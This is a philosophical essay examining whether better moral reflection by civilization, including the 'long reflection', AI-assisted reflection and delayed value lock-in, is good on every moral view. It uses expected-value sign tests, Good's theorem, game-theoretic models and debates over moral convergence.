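# Whether Better Moral Reflection by Civilization Is Good on Every Moral View

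## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Civilizational reflection is a society's sustained examination of what it should value, before or while it makes decisions that are hard to reverse. Several philosophers who study humanity's long-term future, including William MacAskill and Toby Ord of Oxford, argue that humanity should do far more of it. The proposal is appealing partly because it seems neutral between moral views. A Catholic, a libertarian and a utilitarian disagree about what a good future contains, but each might want people to think harder before anyone settles the question permanently.

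A moral view is a set of standards by which a person or group ranks outcomes or acts. It may be a philosophical theory, a religion or an unwritten tradition. In *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), MacAskill hoped for an aim that "all sorts of different value systems will agree is good". *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces a passage of the same interview in which he named some candidates: higher intelligence, better knowledge of the facts, more empathy, more time and more cooperation. He thought these were good on more or less any moral view that might prove correct. Brian Tomasik, who writes on the reduction of suffering, has also argued that people with very different values gain from such work.

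### Three proposals in one

One part is AI-assisted moral reflection, in which people use AI systems to examine their own values. For example, a man deciding whether his mother should move into a nursing home might ask a chatbot for the best case against the option he prefers, and notice that he had mistaken his own convenience for hers.

Another part is better collective epistemics, meaning the practices and tools by which a society forms true beliefs, such as forecasting, fact-checking and open debate. For example, if a photograph of a flood circulates in a town and a reader finds that it was taken abroad ten years ago, a correction beneath it can improve people's beliefs without changing their values. *The Precipice* (2020), Ord's book on existential risk, gives a reason to work on this: truth is only one of the things that help an idea spread, and truth matters more where people practise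 rigorous debate.

The remaining part is the delay of value lock-in, an event after which one set of values governs the future and is very hard to change. A delay keeps the choice open but doesn't by itself teach anyone anything, as when three siblings inherit a farmhouse and agree not to sell it for two years.

A society could reflect on its values, be well informed, or keep its options open without doing the other two. A country whose citizens discuss moral questions with chatbots every evening might still believe any rumour it hears and be about to adopt a constitution that no one can amend. A dictatorship with excellent statisticians might forecast well but permit only one creed, never examine it, and plan to make it permanent. Two hostile empires, each strong enough to stop the other from imposing its values, will prevent lock-in for as long as the stalemate lasts, even if their peoples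 are ignorant and incurious. An argument that everyone should welcome better fact-checking therefore does not by itself show that everyone should welcome moral reflection or delay.

### The long reflection

The best-known proposal joins all three. In the 2018 interview, MacAskill described a "long reflection" in which humanity first reduces the risk of extinction to almost nothing, then spends tens of thousands of years working out what is valuable before it settles the stars or builds civilization in one particular way. He imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. He compared humanity to a young person choosing a career, who ought to give the choice at least a few minutes, and said that tens of thousands of years would be the equivalent for a civilization that may last billions of years.

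The post *what is existential security* lists the three phases of Ord's plan for humanity: reaching a state in which the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe is low and stays low, then the Long Reflection, then achieving humanity's potential. In the passages that MichaelA collects, Ord guesses that the Long Reflection would be worth spending centuries or more on, and he compares it to the Renaissance, with ordinary life and most kinds of progress carrying on. People could act before finishing the inquiry, but they would need enough confidence in the broad shape of their aim before each irreversible step. Ord also suggests minimising lock-in as a guiding principle and modelling the few necessary commitments on constitutions, which later generations can change, but only with great difficulty.

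MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), as excerpted in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, defines the long reflection as "a stable state of the world in which we are safe from calamity" and can debate the nature of the good life. The book allows "many centuries" for it. MacAskill also acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which a society has to fix some institutions in place to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he says that if lock-in is coming anyway, we should push for values that are open-minded and morally exploratory, though removing the risk altogether would be better.

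The EA Forum's *Long reflection* gives estimates of how long the reflection would last, starting at Ord's centuries. MacAskill floated a million years in a podcast, and Wei Dai, in a 2019 essay on the difficulty of philosophy, wrote of "thousands or millions of years". This wide range shows how sketchy the proposal still is. Critics also doubt that humanity could become safe enough for a long reflection without first making the irreversible decisions it meant to postpone.

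Advanced AI makes this question urgent because it could speed up moral reflection but could also cut it off. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that AI might speed up ethical thought so much that the whole process takes about a decade of calendar time. In an earlier podcast, he called it reckless to tell an AI system to find out what is right and then do it. He would prefer that AI systems supply arguments, and perhaps new moral experiences, while people continue to make the moral judgements or hand them over very gradually.

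Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, describes a concrete way that lock-in could happen. It supposes that one power dominates the world after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as people at intellectual work. That power trains an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, puts the police and the army under its control, and stores copies of it in many places. From time to time, the power reloads the original to check that later versions have not drifted. Past regimes have tended to loosen as their founders died and their heirs thought differently, but this one would not have that weakness. Overcoming Bias questions the general idea, because firms, cities and nations can already outlive any person and yet their values change, and software still decays even though anyone can copy it perfectly. This is a good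 objection to the idea that immortality alone would freeze values. It is weaker against periodic checks with the original, which are designed to catch drift, though nobody has shown that such checks would work for centuries.

### What there is to get right

Both moral realists and anti-realists can have reason to care about moral reflection. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, defines moral realism as the view that there are objective facts about value, true independently of what anyone thinks. Anti-realists deny this. For a realist, moral reflection can succeed or fail at discovering these facts. An anti-realist can still worry that the future will not match her values, or the values she would hold after careful thought (her idealised values). MacAskill proposes that where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an anti-realist can substitute the preferences she would have after some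 ideal process of reflection. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* similarly argues that someone who wants to fill the universe with beauty should think carefully about how to do it, whether or not beauty is objective.

The translation works for one person but less well for many. A realist who trusts reflection has a reason to want everyone to reflect, including her opponents, because she thinks they are all looking for the same correct view. An anti-realist is looking for her own idealised values, which may differ from her neighbour's, so she has good reason to reflect but a weaker reason to want him to.

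Moral uncertainty, the lack of confidence about which moral view is right, can trouble people on both sides of that divide. People usually induce it by pointing to history. Aristotle, a brilliant moral thinker, defended slavery, and Kant thought that women had no place in civil society. It would be odd if the present generation were the first to make no mistakes that large. MacAskill complained to Wiblin and Harris that philosophers nevertheless treat moral theories as football fans treat clubs, picking a favourite and then acting as if it were certainly true.

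### The sign test

Expected value is the usual tool for judging whether reflection is good "on" a moral view. To compare two courses of action, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results for each action. MacAskill's example is a glass of beer that is 99 per cent likely to be delicious and 1 per cent likely to be poisoned. Nobody should drink it, because the small chance of death outweighs the large chance of slight pleasure.

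The same procedure gives a test for any intervention, such as a programme of public moral deliberation. For a moral view v, take each outcome o, work out how much the intervention changes its probability, multiply by the value V that o has on v, and sum:

S(v) = Σₒ [P(o | intervention) − P(o | no intervention)] × Vᵥ(o)

If S(v) is above zero, the intervention has a positive sign on v, which means it makes things better in expectation according to that view. If S(v) is below zero, it makes things worse in expectation.

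Suppose a town must decide whether to build on a moor, and someone proposes a year of public discussion first. Suppose also that the discussion would make a compromise more likely.

| Outcome | Change in probability | Value if housing matters most | Value if the moor matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses on the whole moor | −0.20 | 10 | 0 |
| Houses on half of it | +0.30 | 6 | 6 |
| No houses | −0.10 | 0 | 10 |

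For the friends of the moor, the sum is 1.8 − 1.0 = +0.8. For the friends of housing, it is −2.0 + 1.8 = −0.2, so the same discussion is slightly bad by their standards. If they had valued the compromise at 7 instead of 6, their sum would have been +0.1. The result depends on which outcomes the discussion makes more likely and how each side rates them.

The test lets each moral view keep its own units, so nobody has to say how many houses the moor is worth. If the friends of the moor multiply all their values by a thousand, their sum becomes +800, and its sign stays the same. If they add 50 to every value, the sum doesn't change, because the changes in probability add up to zero. Comparison between theories is among the hardest problems in the study of moral uncertainty. If a surgeon could kill one patient to save five, a consequentialist (who judges acts by their results alone) thinks it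 very wrong to refuse, and her opponent thinks it very wrong to agree. There is no agreed answer to the question of which view has more at stake. When an intervention has a positive sign on both views, an uncertain person can act without that answer, which is why people who are unsure about ethics find robustly good interventions so attractive.

The claim covers only whether a programme's value is positive, not how large it is, so a programme may be positive on every view and still do less good, on each of them, than some other use of the money. The verdict may also flip depending on what would have happened with "no intervention". If a view ranks outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another, the expected value cannot be computed, although the verdict is still clear if the intervention moves probability only from lower-ranked outcomes to higher-ranked ones. Views that judge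 acts as well as results fit only if the description of an outcome includes how people brought it about, for example by consent or by force. MacAskill concedes that someone whose morality has no place for better and worse outcomes may find this way of thinking of little interest.

The probabilities in the formula are separate from anyone's moral view. Two believers with the same moral standards can disagree about whether moral deliberation is good or bad because one expects it to deepen faith and the other expects it to lead people to leave the church. Much of the disagreement over reflection is about predictions like these, which evidence can inform.

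### What "every moral view" can mean

The claim is false if "every moral view" means every conceivable view. If we take any view on which reflection has a positive sign and reverse all its values, so that what was good is now equally bad, the sum in the formula turns negative. For the same reason, no intervention that makes a difference on some view can be good on every conceivable view. This refutation carries little weight, since MacAskill remarked to 80,000 Hours that history contains hardly any "effective sadists", people who love suffering as an ideal and work to produce as much of it as they can. But it does show that the claim needs some restriction on which views count.

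The more interesting reading covers every view that many people hold. On this reading, the claim is about people's actual moral opinions and could be true or false. But it is still ambiguous, because reflection may lead people to give up the view they started with. If reflection is judged by the views people hold now, that loss may count heavily against it. If it is judged by the views they would hold afterwards, it might pass by definition. The sign test is therefore worth running only with the views people hold before they reflect.

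A weaker reading requires only that the average value across views be positive, with each view weighted by how likely it is to be right. An intervention that is good on every view in a set meets this test whatever the weights, but so can one that is bad on most of them, because a large gain on one view can outweigh losses on five others. Averaging also needs a common scale across views, which the sign test avoided, and this creates a danger of fanaticism, the verdict that a tiny chance of a large enough good outweighs any certain modest good. Suppose someone gives a one-in-a-million chance to an absolutist view on which a lie is infinitely wrong. A millionth of infinity is still infinite, so that view alone decides the result, and she may not lie even to save a hundred lives.

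### The main families of views

Utilitarians hold that an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, with everyone's wellbeing counted equally. They disagree about when a new life improves the world. On the total view, it does so whenever it contains more happiness than suffering, while critical-level views require happiness to exceed suffering by a wide margin. MacAskill roughly estimates that fish have lived 80 per cent of all vertebrate life-years and human beings less than a thousandth of one per cent. He puts the value of life so far close to zero on the total view and strongly negative on a critical-level view.

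On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for people who exist or will exist anyway. Curing the sick is therefore a gain, but filling a galaxy with happy people who would otherwise never have lived is not.

Suffering-focused views prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. The researcher Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, uses the broader term "downside-focused" for views that in practice, given what people know about the world, mainly recommend making bad outcomes less likely.

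Rights-based views limit what anyone may do to a person, even to bring about a better result. On these views, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others. Some people who hold them treat the limits as absolute, and others allow exceptions when enough is at stake.

Religious views rest at least partly on revelation, scripture or the authority of a teacher or church. Many religions also have long traditions of moral argument. For example, Catholic theologians developed several rival rules for what believers should do when priests disagree about whether an act is a sin. But believers may consider some commitments not open to revision, however good the argument against them.

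Traditionalists hold that inherited practices deserve authority because they contain experience that no single generation could reconstruct by reasoning. Some add that a custom loses part of its worth once people see it as one option among several. On their view, a society that examines all its customs does some harm even if it keeps every one.

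## The argument that reflection benefits everyone

Brian Tomasik wants above all to reduce suffering, and he thinks some popular hopes for the future, such as settling space, would probably increase it massively. He nonetheless argued in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) that "all values have better prospects for being realized" in a slower, more deliberate and clearer-headed world.

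His main example is a race to build advanced AI. Each team must finish first, so it builds something worse than it would with more time and ignores what the other teams want. If the teams can slow the race, they have time to agree on a design they all prefer to the hurried one. People who care about suffering gain too, because developers in a hurry are less likely to add safeguards against suffering within the AI's computations.

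Tomasik also thinks that waiting makes people wiser. He argues that if people in the Middle Ages had rushed to the verge of building AI, they would have made worse decisions about it than people today would, because they had less philosophy, worse political institutions and worse social norms. This argument is less neutral between moral views than the one about races. A medieval abbot could easily agree that a ruinous war with a neighbouring bishop would serve nobody's values, but if he saw a modern secular city, he might deny that the intervening centuries had served his own.

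The phrase in the essay's title comes from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who recommended prioritising intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. Tomasik would replace "risk" with "suffering". He tentatively favours philosophy, social science and a cosmopolitan outlook over faster technology. He is less sure about forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, which might also speed up technology or arms races. Convergence Analysis, a research group, points out that reducing risk is not the same as doing good. Its example is slowing down a technology that has a tiny risk and large benefits for people alive now, which would reduce risk but could still be a mistake.

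Tomasik's argument also requires that reflection be widespread. If most of society slows down to think while the people chasing fast breakthroughs carry on as before, the careful people are less likely to make those breakthroughs first, and everyone may end up worse off than if nobody had paused.

### Keeping options open

Another argument doesn't depend on races. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that people who are deeply unsure about their ultimate aims should see great value in preserving, and ideally improving, their ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. The benefit of being able to decide later is called option value.

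Suppose a woman owns a valley that she can flood to make a reservoir, which would be worth 60 to her. The unflooded valley is worth 100 if a rare orchid grows there and nothing if it doesn't, and the two are equally likely. If she decides now, she should flood it and get 60. If she waits for a survey, she can keep the valley when it is worth 100 and flood it when it is worth nothing, which gives her 80 on average. The survey adds 20, so she should wait for it unless the delay would lose her more than that.

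Now suppose somebody else will decide after the survey. If he plans to flood the valley whatever the survey finds, she gains nothing by waiting. If he wants the opposite of what she wants, he will flood the valley when the orchid is there and keep it when it isn't, and her average falls to 30. So an open choice can be worth less to her than a closed one. In the same way, a Catholic who helps keep humanity's options open leaves the decision to whoever is in charge in a few centuries, and those people may not be Catholics.

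Survival also isn't enough to keep options open, since a civilization can survive under rulers who never let it change course. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects Bostrom's principle that people who care impartially about the long term should focus solely on reducing existential risk. It argues that many interventions can change the long-term future in other ways. The option-value argument supports delaying value lock-in as well as preventing extinction.

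### Good's theorem

The valley's owner illustrates a general theorem. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never lowers her expected utility (expected value, judged by her own preferences) by looking at free evidence before she acts. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) recounts that Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage had already proved similar results, and that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

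The proof rests on one inequality. Let f(j, k) be the amount that act j contributes to her expected utility through the case in which the observation has result k. Then:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

On the left, she picks the best act after seeing the result, while on the right she picks one act to cover every result. The left side can't be smaller, because she could still pick the same act whatever the result, and it is larger whenever no single act is best for every result.

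In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare someone who gets free information before choosing to a government that may set a different tax regime in each American state. If the government picks the best regime for each state, total income will be at least as high as under any single national regime. They also discuss a bet on a horse with a 50 per cent chance of winning. A one-dollar bet wins or loses a dollar, so it is worth nothing on average. A free tip is equally likely to be good or bad, and the horse wins 80 per cent of the time after a good tip and 20 per cent after a bad one. Someone who bets only after a good tip makes 60 cents per bet on average, and she bets half the time, so the tip is worth 30 cents to her.

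A free observation takes no money or time and forgoes no other opportunity. The observation also must not affect anything on which the success of her act depends. Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem may fail even under these conditions. They describe an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 possible positions, which an observer can read only to within one position. If the hand points to 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she concludes that the number is probably even, and she is wrong. She is misled in the same way wherever the hand points, so if she is about to bet on odd or even, she does better not to look. Good's proof assumes that the possible findings don't overlap, but what she would learn at 52 overlaps with what she would learn at 53. Philosophers dispute whether this is the right account of her evidence. If it is, reflection on one's own values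 could have the same problem, because people often can't tell exactly which considerations have moved them.

### From one person to a civilization

Good's theorem is about one decision-maker with one set of preferences, but a civilization's members have different goals and react to what others learn. Those reactions can make knowledge harmful to the person who acquires it.

Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, give the example of two firms that sell the same product. Production is free, and the price is 12 minus the firms' total output. If the firms choose their outputs simultaneously, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If instead the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing its own, and the first firm knows this, the first firm makes 6 units and the second firm's best response is to make 3. The first firm then earns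 18 and the second earns 9. The second firm earns 7 less than before because it knows more and its rival is aware of that. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that nearly every game allows some small change that gives a player more information and makes her worse off, unless one restricts which changes are possible. They also identify conditions under which every player would gain if all of them knew less.

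Public knowledge can cause similar trouble. *The Two Faces of Information*, an economics working paper, describes conditions under which precise public information harms society even though it is free, because it stops people from sharing risks. If everyone knows whose house will burn down, nobody will insure it. Some moral agreements resemble insurance. Two denominations might promise to tolerate each other while neither knows which will be in the majority in 50 years. A reliable forecast would give the future majority less reason to make that promise.

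### Learning about values

Another gap in the argument is that Good's theorem covers learning about facts, whereas moral reflection is largely about aims. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, try to fill it. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare wild orange and both claim it. At first they consider only dividing it or fighting over it. After some thought or conversation, they find that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind for its zest, so both can have what they care about most.

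London and Mohseni treat reflection as splitting a rough option, such as "divide the orange", into more precise ones. They assume that a person's present estimate of the rough option's value equals the average of the estimates she might reach after reflection. If she thinks the precise options may differ in value, she should expect to gain by distinguishing them, because she can then choose the best one instead of accepting the average. If each round of reflection takes the same effort and brings a smaller gain than the last, she should stop when the next round's gain would not justify the effort.

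They then prove that in a symmetrical bargaining problem, both parties can expect to gain from such reflection. The gains are largest when they care about entirely different things, and in the ideal version of the orange case both payoffs double. This is probably the best formal support for the claim that reflection helps people with different values, and it suggests that moral diversity can make reflection more useful.

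However, each bargainer in the model cares only about what they receive. The arborist doesn't care what the baker does with the rind. If she thought it a sacrilege to cook with such a rare fruit, learning that the baker wanted the zest wouldn't end the quarrel. London and Mohseni also leave out cases where a person comes to care about something new, and model only people who become clearer about commitments they already have. The theorem therefore doesn't address what may be a believer's main fear about reflection, which is that he will lose his faith.

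Their result about direct conflict is weaker. They start with a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and prove that reflection raises the players' total expected payoff, provided they settle on the best stable outcome. One player could still lose while the total rises. The proof also assumes that when a player discovers a new distinction, whatever helps one side doesn't tend to hurt the other, which is doubtful for bitter moral opponents.

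### Six premises

These arguments explain how reflection can help people who disagree, but they take a good deal for granted about the people and their circumstances. The full case for reflection, on each widely held moral view, relies on six premises:

1. Reflection moves people towards what each view approves.
2. The holders of each view accept reflection as a judge of that view.
3. Better thinking improves people's aims and not only their power to achieve them.
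4. Waiting costs little.
5. Reflection doesn't spoil bargains between people with different views.
6. Nobody steers the process towards a conclusion chosen in advance.

The first premise is more plausible if it means that people's conduct will improve by the standards of views they don't hold than if it means that every view will gain a larger share of followers. For example, atheists who reflect might remain atheists but become more willing to let Catholics run their own schools. Every view can't gain a larger share, because the shares always add up to 100 per cent. Catholics and atheists may each expect an open debate to increase their own share and reduce the other's, but they can't both be right.

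Reflection can also be good on a moral view even if one premise fails. Catholics might lose some members to reflection and still judge the result an improvement if their neighbours became much more generous and less hostile. Whether the overall effect is good depends on the sizes of these effects, so the premises describe conditions that favour reflection rather than a strict test.

### Which views count

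Even if all six premises hold, whatever is good on one view is still bad on its exact reverse. Few people hold the exact reverse of anyone else's morality, but partial reversals are common. Two neighbours may agree about schools, taxes and the treatment of animals, and disagree only about whether archaeologists may open ancient graves. If a public debate mainly leads archaeologists to open more graves, it is good on one neighbour's view and bad on the other's.

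London and Mohseni accept a limit of this kind. Their result about conflict fails if the players are certain that one side's gain will remain the other's loss however finely they describe their options. They think such certainty is appropriate in chess and poker, but that conflicts in markets and diplomacy are rarely so rigid. Some moral disputes are more rigid than others. Two groups that want different amounts of farmland in a valley can usually find a better division. A group that wants a hotel on a sacred mountain has less to offer believers who think a small café there would be just as bad.

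One could defend the claim that better reflection is good on every moral view by excluding any view on which it turns out to be bad, but the claim would then be true by definition and uninformative. It would be almost as uninformative if it covered only the views of people who already welcome reflection, since most of them welcome it because they expect it to do good by their own standards.

It is better to consider only widely held views, whatever they imply about reflection, so that religious, traditionalist and suffering-focused views can still prove to be exceptions. However, popularity is poor evidence of moral truth, as the long acceptance of slavery shows. Agreement among popular views would therefore show that reflection has broad support, but not that it is good on the correct view.

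One could instead restrict the intervention by giving every group a veto over any outcome it considers worse than the present. Nobody could then lose relative to the present. But a veto also protects present wrongs. Slaveholders with a veto could have blocked abolition, so opponents of slavery would have had good reason to reject the arrangement.

### Tomasik's two caveats

Tomasik himself warns that an intervention can give everyone more resources without giving everyone more of what they want. He imagines a Stone Age world with two tribes. One thinks the Earth is beautiful in its natural state, and the other wants to develop it for human use. While both remain ignorant, the preservationists get their way by default. If both become wiser, development becomes possible, and the preservationists are worse off in expectation, even if they gain more wisdom than their rivals.

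He calls the example somewhat misleading, because wisdom also helps people cooperate. Without it, the developers might start a war, and if they won, the preservationists would lose everything they valued. Wiser tribes might agree on modest development with safeguards for nature. This reply works if the developers would gain the power to develop anyway, but not if wisdom gives them that power, since the preservationists prefer an untouched Earth to even the best compromise.

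Tomasik's other caveat is that reflection and education may not benefit every view, even if they leave each with the same share of the population. The idea that everyone gains is roughly right for elections, where shares of the vote matter, but the absolute number of people who hold a view sometimes matters more. For example, many altruists support disaster shelters that would help civilization recover from a near-extinction, partly because they want humanity to settle space. Tomasik thinks that people who prioritize reducing suffering should probably oppose the shelters, because shelters make space settlement more likely without making humane values more likely.

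Suppose the amount of work on shelters is proportional to the number of supporters minus the number of opponents. At first there are 10 supporters and 1 opponent, a difference of 9. Education then multiplies both groups by 100, to 1,000 supporters and 100 opponents, a difference of 900. The ratio is still ten to one, but there is 100 times as much work on shelters, and the opponents are worse off. Tomasik hopes such cases are rare and advises suffering reducers to look out for other cases like this. His general optimism assumes that most of what better-educated people do is good both for those who want more happiness and for those who want less suffering.

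### Shares and harms

A simple model combines the two caveats. Suppose that a society has resources R and that the holders of some view control a share s of them. They gain one unit of value from each unit of resources they control and suffer a harm h from each unit that other people use. The value of the situation on their view is:

V = Rs − hR(1 − s)

Suppose also that reflection makes the society richer, so that R rises from 100 to 300, but draws people away from the view, so that s falls from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. The result depends on h:

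| Harm per unit others use (h) | Value before | Value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 19 | 43.5 | +24.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| About 0.026 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 | 0.75 | −4.75 |

If h is zero, the holders of the view don't mind what other people do, and they gain even though their share has halved. If h is negative, they partly approve of what others do and gain much more. But they lose from reflection once h exceeds about 0.026. At that threshold, the harm from each unit that others use is less than a thirtieth of the good they get from a unit of their own. Such small harms outweigh their gains because other people control 95 per cent of a much larger total.

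Even a constant share doesn't guarantee a gain. If s stays at 10 per cent while R triples, V triples too, whether it is positive or negative. When h is 0.2, for example, V falls from −8 to −24. As in the shelters case, the two sides grow in proportion and the minority loses.

The model assumes a linear view, on which doubling the resources that are used well always doubles the value produced. It fits a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible better than it fits a religious community that mainly wants to be left alone in one valley. The community would gain little from tripled resources, but it might also suffer little from what happens elsewhere.

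The model also holds h fixed, whereas Tomasik's reply about the tribes suggests that wiser people would do less harm to one another. If h starts at 0.05 and the other numbers change as in the table, people who hold the view gain from reflection if it reduces h by more than a third, to below about 0.033.

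## Whether reflection leads people to the same values

Much of the case for reflection depends on convergence, which happens when people who start with different values reach the same ones after reflecting. Someone who helps keep humanity's options open leaves the final choice to other people, and she has little to fear from them if reflection would lead them to the values she would reach herself.

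*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers a precise version of this hope, which it calls "WAM-convergence", for widespread, accurate and motivational. Under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would accurately understand what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it. Conditions are reasonably good if nothing, such as an early lock-in of values, blocks a very good future that most people want.

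Each part of the definition is needed. A country could agree on a mistake, or nearly everyone in it could come to believe, correctly, that eating meat is wrong and still eat it. But if all the parts were assured, even a world dictator might do well in the end, because he would work out what is good, come to want it and mostly achieve it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay held this view.

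The motivation in question is a desire to do whatever turns out to be best, which philosophers call wanting the good *de dicto*. Someone wants the good *de re* if she wants some particular thing that she happens to think is best. Suppose two sisters give to a donkey sanctuary because they believe it is the best use of their money. Both then read convincing evidence that a clinic would do far more good. One moves her donation, but the other keeps giving to the sanctuary because she cared about donkeys all along. Forethought thinks most people resemble the second sister, in that they like a number of things, including their own power, and want more of them. If so, people could learn a great deal from reflection without changing what they do.

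### Why people agree as much as they do

People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are worth having. But these goods help with almost any aim, so agreement about them may hide disagreement about aims. Hedonists, who think wellbeing consists in pleasure, and people who think it consists in getting what one wants both want children to be healthy, though neither group values health for its own sake. With far better technology, the hedonists might redesign life as undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which the other group would regard as close to worthless. Forethought compares this to a fork in the road, where the branch that leads to a nearly ideal future on one view closes off the nearly ideal future on the other.

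Pressure to conform also produces agreement. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pushed it hard to stop. In 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Their disapproval may be sincere, but it began with government pressure rather than a better argument.

People have done very little moral reflection so far, and their values may move further apart as they do more. Forethought compares them to walkers who leave the same spot in different directions. The walkers must be close together after 10 metres, but they may be far apart after 100 miles. If their directions differ by only one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and about a mile and three-quarters apart after 100 miles. Future people may also be able to alter their own minds, or take advice from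 AI systems with different training and personalities, which would give them many more directions to take.

The comparison with walkers explains why present agreement is weak evidence of later agreement, but it doesn't show that people will drift apart. It assumes flat ground, and walkers who set out in quite different directions may still meet if the land slopes towards one valley. Whether people drift apart depends on whether something leads those who reflect towards the same values.

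### What moral progress is evidence of

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Michael Huemer (2016) argues that history reveals such a pull toward liberalism, by which he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Slavery, which the Bible accepted, is now illegal everywhere.

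Huemer argues that moral change has not been a random walk, because the changes on slavery, war, torture and votes for women all fit one coherent outlook, have run in the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society. He thinks the best explanation is that liberalism is correct and people are slowly discovering this, much as societies with very different stories about the Earth's origin came to accept one account.

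Huemer's mechanism relies on the people in each generation who are slightly less biased and slightly more perceptive than their neighbours, and they need not be moral geniuses. John Locke argued for tolerance of other religions but not of atheists, and once people had accepted that much, tolerance of atheists was a shorter step. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they reason better than their opponents and more often hold influential positions.

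A common objection is that people today judge the past by values that the past produced, so history will look to them like progress towards their own views. Forethought suggests that if Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be much more authoritarian, and people might well call the result progress. This objection undermines the simple argument that values have improved and will keep improving. It is less effective against Huemer, who infers that liberalism is correct from the direction and coherence of the trend.

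To answer Huemer, a critic needs another explanation of the trend. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, points out that the changes influenced one another. Slavery was often a racist practice, so opposition to one strengthened opposition to the other, and the American Revolution set an example for the French. Countries negotiated the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights together at the United Nations, after a war that had shocked many of them, rather than each discovering human rights on their own. They also became more alike in wealth, technology and trade, and societies with similar problems often adopt similar norms.

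Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, puts more weight on self-interest, since most people dislike being bullied. Drawing on anthropologists, he argues that hunter-gatherers overthrew their tyrannical leaders and set up fairly equal societies, that agriculture brought hierarchy back, and that people have since resisted it whenever they could. On this account, the modern trend is partly a return to that earlier equality, and greater safety and prosperity push people further towards liberalism by making empathy easier. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, similarly holds that rising wealth fits the data better than the slow learning of moral truth. It also questions whether opinion varies less today than it did thousands of years ago, so values may have changed without converging.

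None of this disproves realism, and Cofnas concludes that convergence by itself supports neither side. *Moral Teleology*, a book that credits cultural evolution, accepts that the progress is real but rejects the realist explanation of it. But these replies weaken the trend as evidence about reflection. If people became more liberal because they grew richer, or because a powerful neighbour insisted, we can infer little from their history about what they would do if they thought harder. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* makes this point against the philosopher Michael Smith, who reasoned that moral argument has tended to produce agreement and that fully rational, informed people would therefore settle their remaining disagreements. Because people can come to agree for reasons unrelated to argument, Smith would first have to show that argument produced the past agreement.

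The end of slavery shows how hard it is to separate the effects of reflection from those of economic conditions. Moral objections to slavery were familiar well before the abolitionist movement gathered strength. Hopster cites historical work by Pleasants arguing that the movement could succeed only once wage labour offered a workable alternative. Reflection may have led people to object to slavery, while economic change made it practical to act on the objection. This history gives little reason for optimism about a future in which machines do most work, since human labour might then have no economic value and the pressures that favoured liberal societies might disappear.

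Hopster does give reasoning an independent role. People dislike being caught in an inconsistency, and campaigners for racial and sexual equality made good use of this. The dislike leads people to resolve the inconsistency, but it doesn't determine how they resolve it. Suppose a landlord condemns a rival for evicting a widow in January, and is then reminded that he is evicting a tenant himself. He may let his tenant stay, or he may decide that widows are a special case.

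How much moral progress people have made depends on the moral view used to measure it. On the total view, it is a loss when happy lives are never created. Forethought estimates that the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman. Factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. Many past reforms came about because the victims protested, went on strike and formed movements. Chickens and people who don't yet exist cannot do this, and engineers might design digital minds that never complain. But Cofnas notes that concern for animals has grown in much of the world without any protest from the animals, so moral concern can also spread in other ways.

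### Facts, mistakes and better reasoners

Correcting mistakes is a more promising source of convergence. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because one expects doctors to start pressing frail patients to die and the other does not. Hopster mentions a larger example, the existence of God, which is not itself a moral question but underlies many moral disputes. If much moral disagreement depends on such nonmoral questions, better evidence and clearer reasoning should reduce it.

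AI might let people reflect both better and for longer. Bostrom once compared the most celebrated human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. Forethought thinks AI systems will probably reason about ethics better than any human, and that each person could eventually run billions of simulations of themselves reflecting for millions of years from different starting points.

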